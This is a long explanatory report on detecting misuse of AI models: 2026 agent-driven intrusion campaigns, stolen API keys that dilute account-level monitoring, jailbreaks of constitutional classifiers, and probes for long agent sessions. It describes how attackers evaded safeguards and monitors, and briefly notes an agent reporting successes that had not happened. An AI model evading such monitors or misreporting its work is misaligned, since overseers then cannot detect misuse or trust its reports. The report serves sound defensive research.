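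The way ARiES scores accounts may also have contributed. It gives an account more vulnerability points when the model is more capable of helping with the harm, so the same request could score higher with a newer model. Between a third and a little over half of the accounts were above the line between low and medium risk, so that line must be near the middle of the distribution. A small general increase in scores would have moved many accounts across it.

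The rise is good evidence that the accounts Anthropic caught became more worrying by the company's own measure, but much weaker evidence about attackers in general. Running the same version of the classifiers over both halves of the year would show how much of the increase came from better detection.

### Why a common action proves little

To judge whether an action is a useful warning sign, a classifier's designers have to compare how often it occurs in malicious and legitimate sessions. Statisticians call the result the likelihood ratio:

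likelihood ratio = share of malicious sessions with the action ÷ share of legitimate sessions with the action

It shows how much the action should change an initial estimate, or prior:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one session in 10,000 is malicious, and that users disguise code in 40% of malicious sessions and 20% of legitimate ones. The likelihood ratio is 2, so seeing disguised code doubles the odds that a session is malicious. A reviewer who opened every session with disguised code would still read about 5,000 legitimate sessions for each malicious one.

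The odds would be even only if the action were about 10,000 times as common among attackers. Combining several actions helps in theory. If a session contained ten independent actions, each twice as common among attackers, the likelihood ratio would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance of misuse would rise to about one in 11. But these actions are rarely independent, because a penetration tester may do several of them for the same job, so the combined ratio would usually be much lower.

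The study supplies only half of the likelihood ratio, because it found that 64.7% of the banned accounts disguised code or files but had no comparison group of legitimate testers. Some techniques were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as among all banned accounts. That comparison can help investigators decide which suspicious accounts to examine first, but it can't be used to estimate how many honest users a new classifier would flag. As an example of how safeguards can affect honest users, Mishcon de Reya reports that routine security work triggered those on Claude Fable, a later Anthropic model, in the firm's own tests.

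Anthropic also chose the accounts and scored them, using its classifiers in both steps. If those classifiers tend to miss a certain kind of attack, the sample will contain few examples of it, and a new classifier trained on the sample may miss it too. In a stronger test, outside reviewers would score a mix of sessions from attackers and verified penetration testers without knowing which were which.

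### The behaviours that ATT&CK doesn't name

All 13,873 observations fitted existing ATT&CK categories, which is to be expected because the researchers recorded the activity by matching it to those categories. But Guru and colleagues say version 18 of ATT&CK had no entries for an agent that chains techniques together, chooses its own targets, or decides in real time where to go next. They want MITRE to add categories for such behaviour that cut across the existing tactics, and Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE.

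MITRE has since changed the catalogue. The April edition, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), split defence evasion into two tactics, stealth and defence impairment, so the study's largest category was already out of date when Anthropic published the study in June. The October edition, described in that month's *Updates* (2026), added "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". Rees's study guide, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, lists direct and indirect prompt injection among the new entries. In a prompt injection, an attacker gives an AI system instructions that make it act against its owner's wishes. The prompt injection entries therefore cover ways of manipulating an AI system, rather than intrusions conducted by an agent.

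A missing name may not matter much to a company defending its own network. Verizon's report, as quoted by CGTN (2026), found that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", though it warned that this might soon be out of date. An agent that uses a stolen password still has to log in, and Cardiet and colleagues argue that an unusual login looks the same whether a person or a model makes it.

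The missing categories are more useful to a model's developer, which can see the agent planning and choosing its next step. Consistent names would help the developer label those steps when training a classifier. Anthropic also expects scaffolding to remain a useful sign for longer than hands-on techniques, which are spreading to more of the accounts it bans. But many legitimate customers build scaffolding too, so a classifier for autonomous behaviour would need a comparison with them, just as a malware classifier needs one with penetration testers.

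As well as extending its probes, Anthropic has updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users, according to Guru and colleagues. It is also developing signals for long autonomous sequences, an agent's own decisions about where to move next, and attacks that use tools connected through MCP. It now directs riskier dual-use work to its Cyber Verification Program, which lets defenders continue using the models. Sessions from that programme could provide the comparison group the study lacked, since Anthropic would have a better idea of which users were legitimate.

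## Intrusion campaigns of 2026 and stolen API keys

The study of 832 banned accounts recorded which techniques people used but not in what order. Anthropic provides some of the missing detail in the cyber part of its September 2026 misuse report, which describes several intrusion campaigns as loops of repeated tool calls. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

No case in the cyber part involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against harmful cyber work. This is encouraging, but the finding, like the study of banned accounts, covers only misuse that Anthropic detected.

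Anthropic is again the main source for these cases, but this time it published indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses, for several of them. Critics had wanted this after the GTG-1002 campaign of 2025. Outsiders still can't check how Anthropic interpreted the traces.

### Malware that agents rebuilt after each detection

Anthropic describes GTG-20006 as a Russian espionage operation and says this attribution is consistent with public reporting linking the actor to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. It copied the mailboxes of at least two drone-component makers. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

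Spies can usually use a piece of malware only until a security company recognises it. The company then distributes a signature, a pattern that lets its products detect further copies, and the attackers have to build something new. GTG-20006 gave that job to agents. Some monitored whether security products detected the group's malware. When a product did, agents changed, rebuilt and retested the malware until nothing detected it. The new version then went onto servers for use against victims. A person stepped in mainly to adjust the written instructions that guided Claude Code.

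The trace of such a loop shows an agent repeatedly building a program, testing it against a security product and editing it. Engineers who test detection rules produce a very similar trace, because they check whether a rule still catches a malicious program after small changes. When the product misses the program, the engineers repair the rule. GTG-20006 instead changed the malware after every detection and stopped once it went undetected. A classifier that sees the whole loop can check which file the agent edits after each result and where the final version goes.

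This won't separate every honest user from an attacker. Some penetration testers also alter their tools until the client's defences miss them, so their work looks like the spies' loop. The remaining difference is that the testers use the finished tool on a client who agreed to the test. If an operator rebuilds the malware in one session and delivers it in another, a classifier has to connect the two sessions to detect that difference.

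Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back to defenders, because attackers can replace a detected tool faster than defenders can write new detections. It qualifies this with "at least in theory". The caution is justified because Anthropic doesn't publish how long a rebuild took or how often the new version worked on a victim's machine. Rebuilding malware also doesn't disguise what the attackers do next. A bulk export of a ministry's mailbox looks the same to the email provider whichever version of the malware they used.

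The group compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used them to reach guests' devices. Anthropic notes that Microsoft's threat intelligence team had published a report on that method in July 2026, which gives this part of the case some outside support.

### Vulnerability research that continued while its owners were away

GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha. Anthropic identified two of them as computing undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive security at a Chinese security company. The group targeted roughly 50 organisations. It copied student data from an education company, gained access to a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

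The group's agents also searched for unknown flaws in security products and network appliances. An agent loaded a product's software into a decompiler, a program that turns compiled software back into roughly readable code. It traced how parts of the code connected, guessed where a flaw might be and compared the guess with a collection of earlier findings. It then wrote code to exploit the suspected flaw, tested it on a copy of the product in the group's lab and revised it until it worked. The working exploit went into the operators' private collection.

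One of these workflows turned up more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a month. The operators confirmed several flaws in one major security product, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of that month's findings were real. That number matters because GTG-1002's agent had often reported successes that hadn't happened.

In the traces, the agents made thousands of decompiler calls, often in long unbroken runs. Like GTG-1002, the operation kept a memory between sessions. This one contained target lists, harvested credentials, progress notes and standing instructions.

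Legitimate product security research can look much the same. Researchers decompile products to find flaws before criminals do, and agents are well suited to long, repetitive searches that run overnight. Researchers also need notes that carry over between sessions. A limit on decompiler calls would therefore mostly affect researchers.

The contents of the memory are more informative, because a researcher's notes should contain code, theories and lab results and have no need for other organisations' passwords. The clearest sign of misuse was that the group studied certain appliances in its lab while a separate workflow tried to exploit the same appliances at several government organisations. The lab sessions alone would look like research, so the classifier has to compare the two workflows. Failure to report a flaw to the manufacturer is weaker evidence, because researchers may take months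 to report it and may do so by email, which the model's developer can't see.

Anthropic calls this a sustained espionage operation. That description fits the thirteen agents that ran on a schedule to collect public material, including American military documents. However, Anthropic also says the operators carried out hands-on intrusions only against victims in China, which is odd for foreign espionage and hard to reconcile with the records from Southeast Asia. The automated workflows may have retrieved those records. The students may have been working for the state, building a portfolio for employers, or both, and the published evidence doesn't show which.

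### Bulk credential checks followed by database exports

GTG-50014 covers several clusters of criminals that Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One French-speaking operator used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. The system verified the credentials it found and sent the valid ones to a messaging group, sorted by source.

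The criminals then used stolen credentials to enter organisations and usually went straight to the databases. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, it also took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which keep users signed in, from over 40 organisations. Agents did nearly all of this work. In another intrusion, the attackers started with a single stolen developer token and gained full control of the victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours.

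The early part of this sequence resembles secret scanning, in which security teams search code for credentials published by mistake. A scanner may check whether a credential still works, because the owner of a live credential needs to replace it urgently. Researchers also scan large numbers of other companies' apps, so even 1.8 million downloads don't prove criminal intent.

Honest scanning and theft differ in what happens after a credential is checked. Once an honest scanner knows the credential works, the next step is to tell the owner or cancel the credential. The criminals instead logged in, explored the system and copied data. A classifier could follow each credential from where the agent found it to every later use, and measure how much data the agent read with it. In an invented example, a scanner and a thief each confirm the same 500 live keys with one tiny request per key, and their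 traces are almost identical until the thief uses three of the keys to export four million customer records.

A record of legitimate security work doesn't rule out theft either. One attacker broke into and extorted two companies, and claimed to have also collected bug bounties (rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from them. If the claim is true, the attacker could have shown genuine payment records to a reviewer who asked for proof of legitimate work.

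### How a stolen key hides its user

An API key is a secret code that a program sends with each request so that the AI company knows which customer to bill. Anyone who copies the key can send requests as that customer. Anthropic says that thieves can sell the keys, use computing power at the victim's expense, and hide their activity under the victim's name.

The cover weakens account-level detection, which assumes that everything in an account comes from the same customer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker sends 400 requests a day, of which 240 look like intrusion work, and that a monitor flags any account where such requests exceed 10% of the total. In the attacker's own account the share is 60%, so the alarm goes off on the first day. If the attacker uses the key of a company that already sends 20,000 ordinary requests a day, the share is

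240 ÷ 20,400 ≈ 1.2%

and the monitor stays quiet. Spreading the same work over eight such companies would reduce the share to about 0.15% in each account.

GTG-50029, a single French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with a political aim), similarly ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys in the spring of 2026, targeting European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The hacktivist built a tool that searched publicly available software packages for keys, checked which ones worked and rotated between them. The requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from one platform, including people's political opinions.

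Banning the account is also a poor response when the key is stolen, because the victim loses a service it pays for and the attacker moves to another stolen key. Cancelling the key does less damage, but someone has to notice the theft first. The victim may be better able to notice it than the AI company, because it knows which programs it runs and can question an unexpected charge.

An attacker who needs only a modest amount of computing can apparently stay hidden much longer than one who resells as much of it as possible. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes cases investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, in which fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day. In one, a botnet made millions of model calls in about 24 hours before the owner's credentials stopped working. By contrast, one of the ShinyHunters affiliates used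 a victim's key for roughly three weeks.

IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* describes underground shops that resell access by routing customers' requests through a pool of stolen credentials. One victim's account could then contain unrelated work by several customers, and one customer's project could be spread over many accounts. Spreading a project this way has an effect like task splitting, even if nobody intended it.

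Before targeting the AI industry, GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, attacked hotel booking and financial platforms, and in one case sought at least $1.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of stolen data. The criminal then used prompt injection to extract credentials, including working API keys for several AI providers, from an AI vendor's automated test environment. From then on, the criminal used the vendor's keys in attacks on that vendor and on unrelated targets.

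That was probably especially good cover, because a company that tests AI systems may send prompts that look like attacks as part of its normal business. The criminal then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. Anthropic says every attempt failed and that the thieves in these cases took keys from its customers, not from its own systems.

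A stolen key hampers classifiers much less when they score each session separately, because the account's other traffic doesn't dilute the suspicious activity. A developer can also look for a sudden change in an account's activity, or for the same targets and instructions appearing under unrelated customers. But session-level scoring leaves out the longer history needed to catch an attacker who spreads the work over many sessions, so the developer has to reconstruct that history by linking sessions to the attacker rather than the account.

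### Decisions that people kept

Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Anthropic found people often oversaw operations rather than carrying them out themselves. But Anthropic said people kept the decisions that mattered most to them and were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money.

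Autonomy varied even within a case. Anthropic uses GTG-20006 as its example of a person making each targeting decision, but the group also had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access and copied victims' cloud files without human involvement. GTG-50014, GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 ran groups of agents for hours or days with little supervision. Some operators also automated part of the checking that people did for GTG-1002. GTG-50020's system retested whether reported access worked, and GTG-50029 had subagents vet findings from different AI models.

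Anthropic also cautions that how autonomous an attack is and how much harm it does are separate matters. Autonomy lets an attacker work faster and reach more victims at lower cost, but a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. This complicates the advice of Guru and colleagues, who treated an agent's ability to chain techniques together as the sign of the most dangerous cases. A classifier for autonomous behaviour might find the operations with the most victims but miss a spy who directs an agent step by step to break into one defence ministry.

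CyberScoop says the report shows that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. This is plausible, since the hacktivist reached 14 organisations alone. But Anthropic doesn't show what the same person could have done without Claude, and the cases it selected are weak evidence of how much AI has helped the typical criminal.

### What Google and OpenAI found

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) draws on Mandiant's investigations of attacks, its own tracking of known attackers and data from Google's platforms. It can therefore study attackers who use any company's model, though it may have to work from what they left on a machine. Anthropic can read an attacker's prompts and tool calls, but only when the attacker uses Claude.

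The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers becoming more productive at reconnaissance, deception and malware development. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that by September, the group had investigated a criminal who used a coding chatbot and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a mass credential theft in under six hours. The agents managed the scanning and fixed problems as they arose.

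Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) said in September that it had "not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets. It had caught a China-linked espionage group using Gemini to design an automated attack framework, but the group never got beyond trying to build it. Two days later, Anthropic published an account of agents that had worked for days with minimal human input.

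Much of this disagreement is about definitions. People still chose the targets in Anthropic's cases, so most of those cases wouldn't count as fully autonomous. Google's six-hour campaign would have fitted easily among Anthropic's more autonomous cases. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from Anthropic's choice of striking cases.

GTIG changed its assessment in November after finding an exposed server running a framework named exploit_agent. The framework compared popular web applications before and after a security update to work out what the update had fixed, then wrote and launched an exploit. Help Net Security quotes GTIG as saying this happened "without a human in the loop for the first time". The server also held data stolen from victims, so this was more than a laboratory exercise. However, the framework was labelled a pilot in its configuration, and the operator seemed to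 favour French media, entertainment and education websites, which suggests that a person still had some say in the targets.

The companies agree that most of the methods are old. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly go after known, unfixed weaknesses, but faster and at a larger scale. Anthropic says that none of its cases depended on an entirely new technique, although GTG-10007 and GTG-50029 both found previously undocumented flaws.

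They also agree that attackers are using public penetration-testing frameworks built around agents. Anthropic found GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 using such frameworks, and names PentAGI as an example. IT-Administrator reports that GTIG saw a modified version of PentAGI scanning many organisations in Asia between late August and early October. In November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using another framework, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, healthcare, government and other sectors.

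GTIG says these frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code. A victim may therefore notice an attack that the model's developer missed because the attacker used a stolen key. GTIG expects the frameworks to become stealthier as they and the models improve.

OpenAI's published cyber cases show less autonomy. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) says that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster, without gaining new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. One set of banned accounts had used ChatGPT for phishing and scripts. OpenAI says their activity overlapped with groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking, which gives the case more outside support than most of Anthropic's cases. The report dates from October 2025, before Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign, so it can't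 show that attackers were still using OpenAI's models this way a year later.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a more recent example, an influence operation whose accounts asked ChatGPT to write posts, format data and write code to automate social media logins. The model helped build the automation, but this is much more limited than an agent breaking into a network and deciding where to go next.

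OpenAI also found attackers using several companies' models for different parts of an operation, and described this pattern again in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026). Google's exploit_agent was connected to several models too, including some that ran locally. One developer might then see only a request to review code while another sees the attempted break-in. Neither would have the whole trace unless they shared what they found, and no developer would have a record of the work done by a local model.

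## Constitutional classifiers for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

The intrusion campaigns of 2026 were hard to detect because many of their tool calls would have been legitimate with the network owner's permission. Weapons knowledge is simpler to screen in one respect, because a public chatbot shouldn't explain how to produce a nerve agent to anyone. A classifier can therefore often judge the information without knowing much about the user.

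Anthropic's constitutional classifiers try to detect misuse using a constitution, a written list of allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation, which was mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains this focus. It assumes that someone with only basic scientific training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. A jailbreak that worked only once would be little help to them, but a universal jailbreak would amount to having a model without safeguards.

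### From written rules to a trained classifier

The developer first writes the constitution in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The chemical weapons version allows categories such as high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and forbids others such as acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A student can ask for help balancing an equation for her coursework, but not for how to synthesise a substance on Schedule 1, the Chemical Weapons Convention's most tightly controlled list.

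The allowed list also contains harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as creating a phishing scam. Other safeguards have to deal with those. Including them trains the classifier to look for chemical weapons rather than for anything that sounds criminal.

Next, a language model writes training examples for every category. Sharma and colleagues used a model that had not been trained to refuse, because it had to produce forbidden questions and answers as well as harmless ones. They translated and reworded the examples, and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added new attacks written by a model and harmless queries collected from contractors.

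This method doesn't require real criminals' conversations, and the developer can respond to a new danger by changing the rules and generating more examples. But the classifier learns from examples written by a model, which may differ from what people really ask.

The developer then trains the classifiers on these examples. The first generation used two fine-tuned language models as classifiers. The input classifier read the user's prompt, and the output classifier read the reply as Claude wrote it, estimating after every token how likely the complete reply was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the reply. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives below fixed limits.

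A reply could still reveal something dangerous before the classifier stopped it. In a test on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 117 replies already contained harmful information by the time the output classifier would have cut them off.

### What the first generation achieved

The prototype was robust but impractical. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make it answer ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a single method that made it answer all ten. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

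Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less compute and refused far fewer requests. Anthropic tested it with 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, of which 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. If Claude alone refused 2% of conversations (an invented figure), it would refuse 2.38% with the classifiers. In the sample of 5,000 real conversations, that is about 19 extra refusals, an increase that wasn't statistically significant. People attacked the prototype, not this version, in the 3,000 hours of human testing often quoted alongside these figures.

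In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a classifier-guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. By the end of the week, four of the 339 participants had done so, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours. Unlike a real attacker, they had an automated grader that told them whether the model's answers were detailed enough, and they faced classifiers that Anthropic left unchanged during the test.

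Government testers also found universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's own account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), describes how the two institutes tested several versions of the classifiers and how one discovery led the company to restructure the system. The classifiers made jailbreaks much harder to find, but not impossible.

### Why the classifier reads the request with the reply

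Attackers got past the first generation of classifiers by disguising harmful material so that the request or the reply looked harmless when classified separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore replaces the separate request and reply classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. For example, the reply "Yes, you can double the batch, but let it cool more slowly" is acceptable if the user asked about jam, but not if they asked about a nerve agent.

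The exchange classifier still checks the prompt first, then examines the reply in small batches of tokens as the model produces it. In human testing, it more than halved the rate at which people found serious vulnerabilities. But it needed 50% more compute than the first-generation design, because a larger model now processes every reply.

### How a cascade saves compute

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost with a cascade. The average cost of checking an exchange is

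cost = *c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ is the cost of the first classifier, *c*₂ is the cost of the second, and *p* is the share of exchanges that the first passes on.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company handles a million exchanges a day and its large classifier costs $0.001 per exchange. Checking every exchange with it costs $1,000 a day. A small classifier that costs a fifth as much can screen them all for $200. If it passes 6% of them on to the large classifier, checking those 60,000 costs another $60, for a total of $260. This cascade saves money as long as the small classifier passes on less than 80% of exchanges.

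The first classifier can produce many false positives without much harm, because a flag only leads to a second check, which the user may never notice. A missed attack is more serious because it never reaches the second classifier. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests, which sent about 10% of ordinary traffic to the second stage. This cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. Part of the saving came from the newer second-stage classifier, which used a third as much compute as the original even without the cascade.

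In the final version, a linear probe does the first check and adds almost no computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion. In the invented example, replacing the small classifier with a probe that costs $2 a day would cut the daily total from $260 to $62.

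The system averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. Training also gives the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores. Otherwise the probe would learn to give high scores to harmless openings just because some conversations that began that way turned harmful later.

When the probe flags an exchange, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads it, and the system combines their scores:

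final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, if the probe scored 2 and the classifier scored −3, the combined score would be −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the reply would continue even though the probe had flagged it. Combining the scores worked better than using either alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

### Robustness, cost and refusals in the 2026 version

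The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Classifier compute (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
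| First-generation design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the final system uses less compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that it would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, whereas the 2025 system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model it guarded.

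The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thinner. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no attack that made it answer all eight questions in enough detail. They found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the first-generation design's rate they would have found about 3.7, so the improvement could partly be luck. The researchers had also replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards since the earlier tests, which makes the results harder to compare. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the cascade without a probe, but experts outside that programme found one with considerable effort, and the same could happen to the final system.

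The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000, comes from a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. In the researchers' own comparison, the first-generation design refused 0.073% of live traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original system because it uses an earlier figure of 0.38%, which was the increase in refusals in a small sample and wasn't statistically significant.

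Scientists ask far more questions near the boundary between harmless and harmful than most users do, so an average over all traffic is also a poor guide to how often their requests are wrongly flagged. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier system, retraining the classifier to resist new jailbreaks raised its false-positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

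### The nuclear classifier

Much of the knowledge needed to write the rules for nuclear weapons is classified, so Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the NNSA began testing Claude in April 2024, and Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

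After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish possible weapons development from discussions of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with the company. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier, much as it had used a constitution to build one for chemical weapons.

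Because the NNSA couldn't reveal classified information and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations, Anthropic generated artificial prompts for the tests, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, the NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

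The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since all the errors were missed harmful prompts, about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). A set of 300 would therefore have contained only about 80 harmless ones. As a rule of thumb, when a test makes no errors, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 divided by the number of cases, which here is nearly 4%. Harmful prompts are rare in real traffic, so even a 1% false-positive rate would make most alarms false.

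Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (August 2025) reported that the classifier was already running on a limited amount of Claude traffic. It soon flagged people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. Anthropic corrected these errors by reviewing summaries of several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

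The NNSA's involvement gives the nuclear classifier more outside support than most of Anthropic's safeguards have. But the agency checked labels on artificial prompts, and Anthropic hasn't published error rates for real conversations.

### From single answers to chains of actions

Constitutional classifiers work best at blocking narrow, recognisable knowledge that a novice would need to obtain many times. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a project in which every step must succeed. They assume that a novice has a 95% chance of completing each step with a full answer and a 50% chance with a partial one. They also assume that a skilled jailbreaker gets full answers to 60% of questions and partial answers to the rest, which gives a 77% chance of completing each step. Over ten steps, the chance of success is about 60% with an unguarded model (0.95¹⁰) and about 7% with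 a guarded one (0.77¹⁰). The researchers acknowledge that real steps aren't independent and that people can recover from a mistake by asking again.

The calculation works less well for an expert who needs help with only one or two steps, and Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker when so little guidance is enough. Anthropic also judged it unlikely that someone could assemble dangerous knowledge from seemingly harmless questions, because the classifiers are designed to prevent this, but that intention is only weak evidence that they succeed.

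Anthropic has since banned working scientists whose projects could have supported biological weapons development, though CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company couldn't say the scientists intended harm. Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that Anthropic's Jacob Klein emphasised that such users rarely ask for a weapon outright. The danger comes from specialised help that builds up gradually.

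Agents make this kind of help easier to get. An agent might collect research papers, clean a dataset, run a prediction program and rank the results, all of which are normal steps in vaccine research. The only harmful part may be what someone plans to do with the ranking. An exchange classifier reads the earlier conversation as well as the latest reply, so it could in principle recognise the purpose of a long session. Splitting the task across sessions or subagents could still hide that purpose.

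The published tests don't show how well the classifiers handle work done by agents. Sharma and colleagues tested a chatbot with preset questions and say its robustness in other settings remains an open question. Cunningham and colleagues also used a fixed set of questions, and scored answers highly if they contained certain details. An agent could do something harmful without writing such an answer.

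A broader classifier catches more of the harmless-looking steps in a dangerous project, but it also interrupts more legitimate research. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier so that people could use the model while the company worked on a more precise one. To limit the disruption to honest users, Anthropic has a less capable model answer most of the queries that Fable 5's safeguards block.

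For Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic has also begun to consider signals of how far it can trust an account, as well as the exchange itself. A university laboratory and a newly created anonymous account could then receive different answers to the same question. This should reduce false positives, as long as the person using the laboratory's account is one of its scientists.

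## Detecting attacks in long agent sessions

An agent's session can be hundreds of times longer than the chats Anthropic used to test its constitutional classifiers, and the harmful part may be a few lines among thousands of lines of ordinary code. Attackers may also split a harmful task into smaller ones, sometimes across several accounts. Researchers have tested ways to detect both kinds of attack, though mostly on artificial sessions.

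### Why probes trained on short prompts missed long attacks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and use little compute.

The harmful training examples were short attack requests selected and labelled by security experts, and artificial conversations that began innocently and became malicious. The harmless ones included ordinary chat and coding traffic with personal information removed. The researchers also added legitimate security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach happened, and artificial conversations about security that never became malicious. These security examples help keep the probe from merely detecting security jargon.

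All this training data was short, with attack requests under 10,000 tokens. For the long tests, the researchers added whole code repositories to a request until the prompt neared Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. In the harmful versions, the attack request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones. An attention probe, which learns to weight some tokens more than others, missed 10% and 88%.

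Averaging fails because the harmless text dilutes the harmful part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a session has 100,000 tokens, of which 20 are harmful. The probe gives each harmful token a score of 1 and every other token 0. The average is

20 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0002

which is practically the same as for a harmless session. If the probe instead averages each stretch of 20 tokens separately and keeps the highest result, the session scores 1.

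But taking the highest score gives the probe many more chances to make a mistake. The session contains 5,000 separate windows of 20 tokens. If each harmless window has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a false alarm, and the windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless session is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

To get this down to 0.1%, the developer would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 5 million per window. Real windows aren't independent, since a session about network security will contain many similar passages, but longer sessions still give the probe more chances to raise a false alarm.

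### Combining token scores

Kramár and colleagues tried several designs between these extremes. Their MultiMax probe has several heads that each learn to detect something different, and it adds up the highest token score from each head. Their rolling attention probe calculates a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

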